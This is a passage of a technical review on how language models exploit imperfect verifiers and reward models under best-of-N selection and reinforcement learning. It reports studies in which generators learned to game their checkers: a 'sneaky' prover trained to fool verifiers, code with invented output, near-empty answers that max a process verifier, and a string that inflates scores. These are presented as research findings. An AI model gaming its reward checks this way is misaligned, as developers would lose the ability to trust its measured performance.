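Suppose a verifier gives slightly higher scores for each of ten quirks of wording or layout, and badly overrates a wrong solution that has all ten. If the original generator includes each quirk independently in one of every eight solutions, about one solution in a billion has all ten. Best-of-N with 60,000 samples then has a 0.006% chance of finding such a solution. In reinforcement learning, a solution with three quirks scores higher than one with two, so training makes every quirk more common. Once each quirk appears in 90% of solutions, still independently, 35% of solutions have all ten.

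That change amounts to a KL divergence of 15.6 nats. Best-of-N would need about 16 million samples to reach the same divergence, and even then it would produce a solution with all ten quirks only 1.5% of the time.

Accuracy can fall even if the verifier scores wrong solutions no higher than correct ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training in which correct solutions and accepted errors earn the same reward, and works out when the reward rises while correctness falls. A toy example shows how this can happen. A generator writes correct solutions 10% of the time, wrong solutions that the verifier accepts 80% of the time, and wrong solutions that it rejects 10% of the time. Accepted solutions earn 1 and rejected ones 0, so the average reward is 0.9. The generator has one adjustable number for each type of solution, and an update changes that number in proportion to the type's frequency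 times its reward above or below the average:

- Correct: 0.10 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01
- Wrong but accepted: 0.80 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08
- Wrong and rejected: 0.10 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.09

Because frequencies must add up to 100%, a type becomes more common only if its number rises by more than the frequency-weighted average, which is 0.056 here. Only accepted errors exceed that average, because they were more common to begin with. Correct solutions become rarer, but the average reward still rises because rejected solutions decline even faster.

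Leniency is therefore especially dangerous in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against seven deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every solution. With one over-lenient checker, true reward ended below that of a control run in every replication. The generator exploited a second over-lenient checker even more. The flawed checkers were hand-built programs, so the experiment shows which errors are dangerous but not whether larger learned verifiers make fewer of them.

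### Rounds of attack and retraining

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained provers against verifiers of several sizes in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their main goal was to make solutions easier for people to check, but they also measured how long each verifier withstood attack. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM8K and used separate halves of the combined set for the prover and the verifier.

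In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first trained a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. They then used PPO to train a prover against it, with a prompt that assigned the prover a helpful or sneaky role. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.

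In round 0, the verifier learned from an untrained prover's solutions. In later rounds, solutions from provers trained in earlier rounds replaced some of these. Both models restarted from their initial weights each round, so only the verifier's training data changed.

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained separate provers purely to attack them, using three different rewards:

| Attack | Reward for a solution | Condition for success |
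|---|---|---|
| Signed relative convincingness | If the score is above average, the excess, counted as positive for wrong answers and negative for correct ones; otherwise −1 | 95% of solutions are wrong and score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| Correctness-gated convincingness | The verifier's score if the answer is wrong; otherwise a fixed penalty | Same as above |
| Goodharting | The verifier's score, whether the answer is right or wrong | Accuracy falls below 20% |

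Goodharting is closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the prover never learns which answers are wrong.

Larger verifiers were harder to exploit. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with one hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with one thousandth of the compute remained exploitable by goodharting and signed relative convincingness until round 4. A hundredth of the compute corresponds to about a tenth of the parameters if developers increase parameters and training text in equal proportion.

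An attack that reduced the prover's accuracy from 80% to 30% would not yet count as successful goodharting. Overoptimization could therefore already have begun in a run where the verifier withstood all 8,000 steps, and a longer attack might still succeed.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested best-of-N on pools split evenly between correct and incorrect solutions from helpful provers. Verifiers from later rounds chose a correct solution more often. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, so some of the improvement may have come from the solutions being easier to judge.

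### Where the size trend breaks down

Training followed much the same course for verifiers with between one thousandth and about one sixtieth of the prover's compute. Outside that range, it did not:

| Verifier compute relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded after round 0 |
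| Equal | No increase in robustness over the rounds |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest two explanations. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, so better examples can't help. A verifier very similar to the prover may be vulnerable because the prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes.

However, they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as a cause. They tuned the mix of solutions from different rounds only for the verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute, and used the same mix for all the other sizes when training with the two roles. The failures at both ends of the size range could be partly due to a mix that suited neither.

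A second set of experiments is another reason for caution about the equal-sized verifier. In these, the prover had no assigned role and trained only on the verifier's score. When the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, the researchers added solutions from throughout its training to the verifier's data and started again. The collapse generally came later with each round at all verifier sizes from 1/10,000 to equal, with some setbacks at 1/1,000. Larger verifiers also led to higher peak accuracy in the prover. Up to a size of 1/100, they needed fewer rounds of retraining to get through all 8,000 steps without a collapse.

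The equal-sized verifier benefited less from retraining than the medium-sized ones. A verifier that is already hard to exploit has less room to improve, so a smaller benefit doesn't necessarily mean the verifier is weak. The failure of equal-sized verifiers may be specific to training with helpful and sneaky roles.

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size but not the prover's, so their results can't show whether robustness depends on the verifier's own size or on the gap between the two models.

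### Adversarial data without more data

Verifiers in every round were trained on the same number of labelled solutions per problem, but by round 4 some of those solutions came from provers that had learned to fool earlier verifiers. The increase in robustness must therefore come from which solutions the verifiers were trained on, not how many.

This supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that labels collected during optimization are especially valuable. It doesn't test their estimate of how far extra rounds move the peak, because Kirchner and colleagues restarted the prover each round instead of continuing to train it.

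A verifier can also learn the wrong thing from adversarial solutions. When Kirchner and colleagues used correctness-gated convincingness throughout training, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed different styles, so the verifier could learn which prover had written a solution instead of whether it was correct. A very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout this training. With signed relative convincingness, it could do so easily in the first round but hardly at all in the last.

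Verifiers retrained on goodharting solutions from one attack became more robust to the other two attacks in some rounds but not in others.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, applied the idea to open-ended answers, which have no answer key. They trained a generator to write answers that the target reward model scored high and a second reward model scored very low. They paired each of these answers with an ordinary one, labelled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

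Reinforcement learning stayed stable for two to three times as many steps against the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model as against a conventionally trained one. In a test with a gold model, the highest gold reward rose only slightly. Adversarial examples thus mainly delayed the decline in gold reward, whereas Aouad and colleagues' law describes how ordinary comparisons raise its peak.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested a method that adds two to five times the original number of comparisons, using answers borrowed from other prompts. It helped, but training was still much less stable than with the 1,000 adversarial pairs, so the gain from those pairs did not come from the volume of data. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the generator worse, possibly because the pairs were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. Two rounds of attack and retraining tripled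 the total computation.

Adversarial training made the reward model last two to three times as long before overoptimization, but raised its RewardBench score only from 83.3 to 84.0. A developer looking at that benchmark would hardly have noticed the improvement.

The same attack allows a rough comparison of much larger reward models. Human judges confirmed that it fooled a 27-billion-parameter model in 100% of tested cases, a 70-billion-parameter one in 83% and Nemotron-340B in 79%. With about 50 cases each, the difference between the last two is within the margin of error. The models also differ in training data, but size alone didn't protect them from a generator trained to find their mistakes.

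*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes work by Juneja and colleagues (2025), who train a generator and a process verifier together so that the generator produces increasingly difficult wrong steps.

### Weak and strong verifiers in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what a generator learns is exploitation of the verifier. They trained generators to answer medical and science questions, using a verifier that decided which rubric criteria each answer met. They used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but was not used in training.

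Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, weighted by importance, all three panel members rejected. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter generator:

| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
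| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel judged that, by the end of the weak-verifier runs, most of the new credit was for criteria the answers did not meet. The true shares are probably higher, because a single dissenting panel member was enough to exclude a case. The weak verifier produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the types of error were almost the same.

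With the weak verifier, the generator's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the generator had lost a quarter of its improvement. With the strong verifier, the score rose until step 350 and then stayed about level.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run against the weak verifier with generators of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. In both runs, the rejected share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter generator and step 200 for the 14-billion one. For the 32-billion one, it was highest at step 400, the last checkpoint, so that run shows no decline. Overoptimization therefore didn't clearly start earlier with larger generators, at least over this range of sizes.

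The weak verifier's scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so they could not be used to detect overoptimization. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a panel. They sampled ten answers from the generator with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the average log probability per token that it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. They call the difference the self-internalization gap. As the gap shrinks, the answers the generator writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

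In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Across the three generator sizes, stopping at that point would have lost at most 0.13% in the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the weak verifier's score was highest. These losses are small, so the panel's score under the weak verifier was closer to a plateau than a collapse.

The strong verifier reduced exploitation, but the study doesn't show that size was the reason. The two verifiers are different models with different training, and each configuration had only one run. Training a generator against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the strong verifier's family, would have been a better test of size. The researchers assessed that model but did not train a generator against it.

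A better verifier also can't fix a flawed rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained generator's answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when judging by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained generator's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding material raised the score. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the generator's rising HealthBench score under the strong verifier doesn't show whether its answers improved overall.

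### Training against mathematics verifiers

Fine-tuning a mathematics verifier can make it more accurate on fixed tests but easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used verifiers that only have to check whether the generator's answer matches a reference answer. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the learned verifier reviewed those the program rejected.

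A 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the learned verifier, compared with 55.0% when trained with the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for verification. On answers that the program had rejected, the fine-tuned model recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But the generator learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, and its best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%.

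The verifier's size did not change, so here more training on labelled examples made overoptimization worse. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were easy to exploit whether or not they had been fine-tuned. In a separate run with a verifier that gave its verdict directly, no exploitation appeared. Khalifa and colleagues found that verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were more robust under best-of-N, so the better design may depend on whether the verifier is used to select solutions or to train the generator.

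### Training against process verifiers

Process verifiers also fail when a model is trained against them. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a process verifier on 10,000 attempts at tasks, then used it to train an agent, a system that carries out tasks through a series of actions. The score the verifier gave the agent kept rising on held-out tasks, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

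The onset of overoptimization can change substantially even when the model type and dataset stay the same. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a process verifier trained on step labels with one trained without them. The generator trained against the verifier with labels collapsed around iteration 30 and began to write empty or extremely short answers. Exploitation came substantially later with the other verifier. If the training method alone can cause such a difference, we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing verifiers from different developers.

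This problem affects the results of Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from the 2024 AIME against two process verifiers:

| Verifier | Parameters | Verifier's score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 1.5 billion | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | At most 3–4% |
| Qwen | 7 billion | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

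The larger verifier, Qwen, failed faster, but probably because of what it measures rather than its size. The Skywork verifier estimates the chance of eventual success, and a solution's score is the score of its last step. The Qwen verifier checks for wrong steps, and a solution's score is the score of its lowest-scoring step. The generator learned to output a single opening sentence with no mathematics, which scores well under Qwen because it contains no wrong step.

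These runs also don't show when overoptimization begins, because accuracy was only 3–4%, or about one AIME problem, and had almost no room to fall. They do show that a verifier's score can rise to its maximum without any improvement in mathematics. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the Skywork-trained generator's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in score disappeared.

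In a fairer size comparison, researchers searched for a 100-token string that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the string raised the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier from 0.31 to 0.92. The best 100-token string found for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork verifier raised the average score from 0.32 to 0.38.

This fits the pattern that larger verifiers are harder to exploit, but Tiwari and colleagues did not train a generator against the larger Skywork verifier, and training might still exploit it. With the Qwen verifier, the same kind of search did not raise scores at all, but reinforcement learning raised them to the maximum within 100 steps.

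## Which errors survive when the verifier grows?

Larger verifiers tend to be more accurate on average and to reject fewer correct solutions, but they do not reliably accept fewer wrong ones. Mistakes that the training labels repeat and mistakes that the verifier shares with the generator are especially likely to persist as the verifier grows. Both lead the verifier to accept wrong solutions, which is the most harmful kind of error when a system selects from many candidates.

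### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones. If errors are random, every wrong solution is equally likely to be accepted, and every correct one is equally likely to be rejected. Systematic errors depend on the problem or on what the solution contains. For example, a verifier might accept any wrong answer that is close to the right one.

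The distinction also applies to the labels a verifier learns from. Suppose labellers mark a wrong solution as correct with probability a, and a correct one as wrong with probability b, whatever the solution looks like. If a solution has probability q of being correct, the probability that it gets the label "correct" is

a + (1 − a − b)q

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses the same formula for the rewards an unreliable verifier gives. If a + b < 1, the result rises with q, so a verifier that learned these probabilities exactly would still rank solutions in the right order. Each label carries less information, but more labels make up for it. With a = b = 0.2, the signal shrinks to 0.6 of its original strength, so the verifier needs roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels.

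Systematic labelling errors don't average out with more labels. If labellers always mark one kind of wrong solution as correct (a = 1), the verifier learns to score that kind as highly as a correct solution.

Egashira and colleagues tested how both kinds of error affect reinforcement learning. They trained generators with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, and added errors to an otherwise exact checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the generator learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

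The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Some checkers that made very few false positives at first still caused a collapse. In one comparison, accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite the higher error rate. The checkers were programs, so the experiment doesn't test verifier size, but it suggests that a larger verifier with a lower error rate is safer only if it avoids the errors a generator can learn to exploit.

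Combining several verifiers has the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of nine leading models used as judges. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

### Labels that repeat the same mistake

Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers, so a flawed solution with the right answer always counted as correct. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates how common such solutions are. Researchers read a 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level. Of the solutions with the right answer, about 8% had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. At the hardest level the share was about 30%, though that figure comes from at most 20 solutions.

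These labels limit how accurate a verifier can be. Suppose half of all solutions reach the right answer and 8% of those are flawed. Then 4% of all solutions are flawed but labelled correct, and a verifier that reproduces the labels perfectly is wrong about that 4%. Suppose also that limited training data causes errors on other solutions, and that the rate of these errors is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels.

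| Labels | Errors from limited data | Errors from wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The first hundredfold increase in labels removes 9 percentage points of error, and the next removes only 0.9. Drawing more candidates doesn't help either, because the verifier gives sound and flawed solutions the same high score if both have the right answer.

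Most mathematics benchmarks cannot reveal this floor because they also grade by final answer. A verifier can therefore reach 100% on such a benchmark while selecting flawed solutions. Coverage has the same weakness. In the 2022 study, the 62-billion-parameter model found the right answer to 84.5% of MATH problems within 256 attempts. When only one attempt reached the right answer, its reasoning was faulty about 30% of the time.

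Lowering the floor requires different labels. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a way to filter training data for a verifier that writes out its checks. The researchers generated several checks for each solution and kept the checks for training only if more than half agreed with the final-answer label. This removes a flawed solution with the right answer if most checks detect the flaw, but keeps it if most miss the flaw.

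Labels for individual steps don't rely on the final answer, but they have their own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. How much this limits a verifier depends on whether the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern.

Using a language model as the labeller can introduce a more dangerous bias than using a simple program. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares the two on 500 answers to MATH problems:

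| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 52 | 0 |
| Language model | 81 | 168 |

At least 81 of the 500 answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the language model's false positive rate was at least 40%. A verifier trained on the language model's verdicts would learn to accept many of the same wrong answers.

### Why false positives matter most under heavy selection

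When a verifier rejects a correct solution, the system can usually draw another. When it accepts a wrong one, the search may end there. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, analyse a system that keeps drawing solutions until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited draws, accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct:

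precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of the generator's solutions that are correct, t is the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts, and f is the verifier's false positive rate. The table starts with a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, then halves each type of error in turn.

| Correct solutions from the generator | Precision at first | With half the false rejections | With half the false positives |
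|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 8.8% | 15.4% |

On hard problems, where correct solutions are rare, halving the false positives nearly doubles precision, while halving the false rejections barely changes precision but reduces the number of draws the system needs.

With a large N, best-of-N acts like a very strict cut-off for accepting solutions, although it has no fixed cut-off. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the verifier's behavior at the strictest cut-offs limits the accuracy a system can reach, and that tests with few candidates cannot predict this limit. Suppose 10% of solutions are correct. If the verifier accepts a correct solution 10 times as often as a wrong one at the strictest cut-offs, accuracy approaches 53% as N grows. If it accepts correct ones 100 times as often, accuracy approaches 92%.

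False positives also harm training more than false rejections do, even when they are random. Gupta and Joshi report a programming experiment in which the false positive and false rejection rates added up to 70% in each run. The generator's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### Larger verifiers are often more lenient

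Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine datasets, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They compared verifier sizes using 21 of these models, which came from four families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model read a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. None had been specially trained as a verifier.

Larger models were more accurate and rejected fewer correct solutions. The false positive rate did not change consistently with size and often rose, for example when DeepSeek models judged solutions from other DeepSeek models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that false positives did not fall steadily with size within one model family, and that mid-sized judges did better than the largest.

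A verifier's accuracy and its false positive rate can both rise as it grows. Suppose half of the solutions are correct. A small verifier that accepts 70% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones is 80% accurate. A larger one that accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 15% of the wrong ones is 90% accurate. But 86.4% of the solutions the larger verifier accepts are correct, compared with 87.5% for the small one, so the larger verifier would do slightly worse in a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts.

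Similarity between the verifier and the generator may explain part of the rise. In Lu and colleagues' tests, models that solved more problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. The researchers also compared the solutions of 12 models and found that a verifier accepted more wrong solutions the more its own solutions resembled the generator's. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' suggestion that a verifier very similar to the prover may be easier to exploit.

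However, when a larger model checks its own work, the generator gets larger too. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators and found that stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to spot. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. This may be partly because the two Qwen models are related, but nearly all the verifiers missed more errors when the generator was stronger.

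Weak generators often contradict themselves, whereas strong ones may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A verifier that mainly checks for contradictions will catch the first kind of error and miss the second.

Zhou and colleagues found that improving a verifier's own problem-solving ability helped less on hard problems. They measured verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at around 0.65 on hard ones. With the hardest problems or the strongest generators, GPT-4o improved the results little more than a 7-billion-parameter verifier did.

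Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems their own answers were more often wrong, so they rejected correct solutions. A verifier could also make the same mistake as the generator and accept the wrong answer because it matched its own.

### A benchmark of plausible wrong answers

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested which flawed answers reward models fail to detect. Their benchmark contains 1,203 pairs, each with a sound and a flawed answer to the same question. 784 pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The remaining 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

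Eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters scored the 967 pairs in the test set. They preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The largest, InternLM2-20B, preferred it in 79.9% of pairs, behind two Skywork models with 3 billion (82.8%) and 8 billion parameters (84.1%).

The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than each of these smaller Skywork models in five of the 13 subcategories, better in six and the same in two, so Liu and colleagues' results don't support their statement that it did worse in most. Its average is lower because of pairs in which the flawed answer addressed a different question. It picked the sound answer in only 66.8% of those pairs, compared with 81.4% and 92.0% for the Skywork models.

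The eight models differ in family and training data, so this is not a controlled test of size. The two InternLM2 models allow a closer comparison, though their training may also differ. The table shows how often each preferred the sound answer.

| Flaw in the other answer | 1.8 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or unsupported authority | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| Broken reasoning | 66.4% | 80.7% |
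| Excessive agreement with the user | 63.3% | 82.9% |
| Answer to a different question | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| Polished style hiding errors | 79.3% | 88.1% |

The larger model did better on four of the five types of flaw but worse on fake authority. That drop is about a dozen answers, so it is weak evidence that size makes this error worse. Even so, the rise in the overall average from 70.0% to 79.9% does not guarantee improvement on every type of flaw.

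Many of the errors shared a pattern that Liu and colleagues could remove without retraining. These reward models score an answer by applying fixed weights to their final internal state. For pairs that had fooled the model, the researchers averaged the difference in internal state between the flawed and sound answers. They then reduced the part of the weights that responded to this difference. On the targeted types of flaw, the eight models preferred the sound answer 21.1 percentage points more often on average. The 0.6-billion-parameter model improved from 53.2% to 85.5%.

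The improvement on new pairs is strong evidence that many of the errors were systematic, because purely random errors would have left no pattern to carry over. But GPT-5-mini wrote all the flawed professional answers, so the edit may partly have taught the models to penalize GPT-5-mini's style. Testing on fixed pairs also doesn't measure how well the edited models would withstand optimization.

### When the training data are the same

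One could reply that comparisons across model families are weak evidence about the effect of size, and that larger verifiers usually do better when the family and training data stay the same. Gao and colleagues' results with reward models and Chen and colleagues' results with process verifiers support the second claim for overall performance, but neither experiment separates false positives from other errors.

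Some of the false positives in larger models may also come from leniency rather than poor judgement. The models that Lu and colleagues tested gave yes-or-no verdicts, so each had its own implicit cut-off. In the earlier example, the larger verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 15% of wrong ones. With a stricter cut-off, it might accept 70% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones, which would beat the small verifier. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so leniency alone doesn't change which solution it picks. A fair comparison would use false positive rates measured after adjusting the cut-offs so that every verifier accepts the same share of correct solutions.

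Zhao and colleagues come closer to a controlled test with trained verifiers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same 180,000 examples, including 20,000 answers with no real content that they labelled as wrong. The larger verifier was slightly more accurate on a standard benchmark (95.2% versus 94.5%) and on a harder version (86.8% versus 84.4%). In a separate test, both accepted almost none of the answers with no real content, so the test could show little benefit from size. These verifiers also saw a reference answer, so the result may not apply to verifiers that judge a solution without one.

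Keeping the training data fixed as the verifier grows also keeps the label errors fixed. Labels based only on the final answer mark a solution "correct" even if it reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. A small verifier that cannot work out the answer may have to judge the reasoning, and could reject such a solution. A larger one may be able to work out the answer and accept the solution, as the label does. Growth could therefore make this error more common while improving measured accuracy. Detecting this would require people to read the reasoning in the solutions each verifier selects.

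## Does scale postpone the decline or change its shape?

Scale could do either, and we can't tell which from the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted. If a larger verifier only postpones the decline, a developer can optimize further before the same decline begins. If it changes the curve's shape, the decline might slow, become a plateau or disappear.

### A test by rescaling

The shapes of the curves can be compared by dividing each curve's gold reward by its peak value, and the amount of optimization by the amount at which that peak occurs, so that every curve peaks at (1, 1). If the rescaled curves for small and large verifiers coincide, scale has only stretched them; otherwise, it has changed their shape.

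Gao and colleagues measured optimization as d, the square root of KL divergence. Let x be d divided by its value at the peak, and y the gold reward divided by its peak value. Substituting the peak positions and heights derived earlier gives

Best-of-N: y = 2x − x²

Reinforcement learning: y = x(1 − ln x)

Rescaling each fitted curve by the position and height of its peak cancels both α and β, so under each method the curves for all reward model sizes coincide exactly, whatever the data. The two coefficients set the peak's position and height, leaving no free parameter for the shape around it.

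The rescaled formulas also imply a point past the peak at which the whole gain has disappeared. Under best-of-N, y returns to zero at x = 2, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak, and under reinforcement learning it does so at x = e, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times that value.

A best-of-N experiment can reach little of this decline. A gain that peaks at 6.3 nats would vanish at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples to reach. Gao and colleagues' largest search reached 10 nats, so it could have covered the full rise and fall only for a reward model that peaked by 2.5 nats, or about N = 32.

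The good fit across sizes is still some evidence against a large change of shape within the measured range, since a very different curve would have fitted badly. A more sensitive test would add a coefficient for shape. One candidate is

R = αd − βd^(1+γ), which rescales to y = x(1 + γ − x^γ)/γ

Setting γ = 1 gives the best-of-N formula, and letting γ approach zero gives the reinforcement learning formula. If the best-fitting γ stayed constant as verifiers grew, scale would only stretch the curve.

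The result also depends on whether the horizontal axis shows KL divergence or N. Doubling every KL divergence roughly squares every large N, so curves that coincide after the KL axis is rescaled by a constant factor do not coincide after the same kind of rescaling on the N axis.

### A model in which the shape changes

Suppose each sampled solution to a problem is correct with probability 0.05. With a much smaller probability ε, it is a fooling solution, meaning a wrong one that outscores everything else. All other wrong solutions score below the correct ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the sample contains a correct solution and no fooling solution, so

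accuracy ≈ (1 − 0.95^N)(1 − ε)^N

The table shows what happens as the verifier improves and fewer solutions fool it. The last column gives the KL divergence at which accuracy has halved, divided by the KL divergence at which accuracy peaks.

| Fooling solutions (ε) | N at the peak | Accuracy at the peak | N when accuracy has halved | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 35 | 0.59 | 122 | 1.5 |
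| 1 in 1,000 | 77 | 0.91 | 789 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 122 | 0.99 | about 7,100 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 167 | 0.998 | about 69,500 | 2.5 |

The ratio in the last column rises, so the verifier does more than stretch the curve. Stretching alone would keep the ratio constant, as it is under the best-of-N formula, where it is always 2.9. Each tenfold cut in ε moves the peak only about 45 samples later but makes the decline after it ten times slower.

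The onset understates the improvement, as in the earlier invented example. At N = 1,000, cutting ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises accuracy from 0.37 to 0.90.

A benchmark averages over many problems, so its curve can look very different from the curve for any single problem. Suppose the problems' fooling rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one in a hundred. At a given N, best-of-N mostly fails on the problems whose fooling rate exceeds 1/N. Each tenfold increase in N then lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points, so accuracy falls nearly linearly with KL divergence. The −βd² term in the best-of-N formula is also linear in KL divergence.

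In this model, a larger verifier that made every fooling solution ten times rarer would shift the line by 2.3 nats without changing its slope. A verifier that eliminated fooling solutions from half the problems would halve the slope. The fall in β that Gao and colleagues measured looks more like eliminating errors on some prompts than making every error rarer. This interpretation is speculative, because gold reward is not accuracy and other mechanisms could produce the same line.

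### What the ROC curve determines

A verifier's ROC curve plots T, the share of correct solutions accepted, against F, the share of wrong solutions accepted, for every cut-off a developer could apply to the verifier's scores. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N accuracy on a single problem depends only on this curve and on π, the share of the generator's solutions that are correct.

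The argument is short. Take a wrong solution that a fraction F of wrong solutions outscore. Another random solution scores below it with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F))

The wrong solution wins if all N − 1 others score below it. For a randomly drawn wrong solution, F is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Averaging over F and adding up the chances for all N candidates gives

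accuracy = 1 − (1 − π)·N·∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

The slope of the ROC curve at a given cut-off is the likelihood that a correct solution receives that score, divided by the likelihood that a wrong one does. If the slope keeps decreasing from left to right, the curve is concave and a higher score always means a solution is more likely to be correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy then never falls as N grows. Accuracy can fall only if solutions in some range of high scores are less likely to be correct than those scored just below that range.

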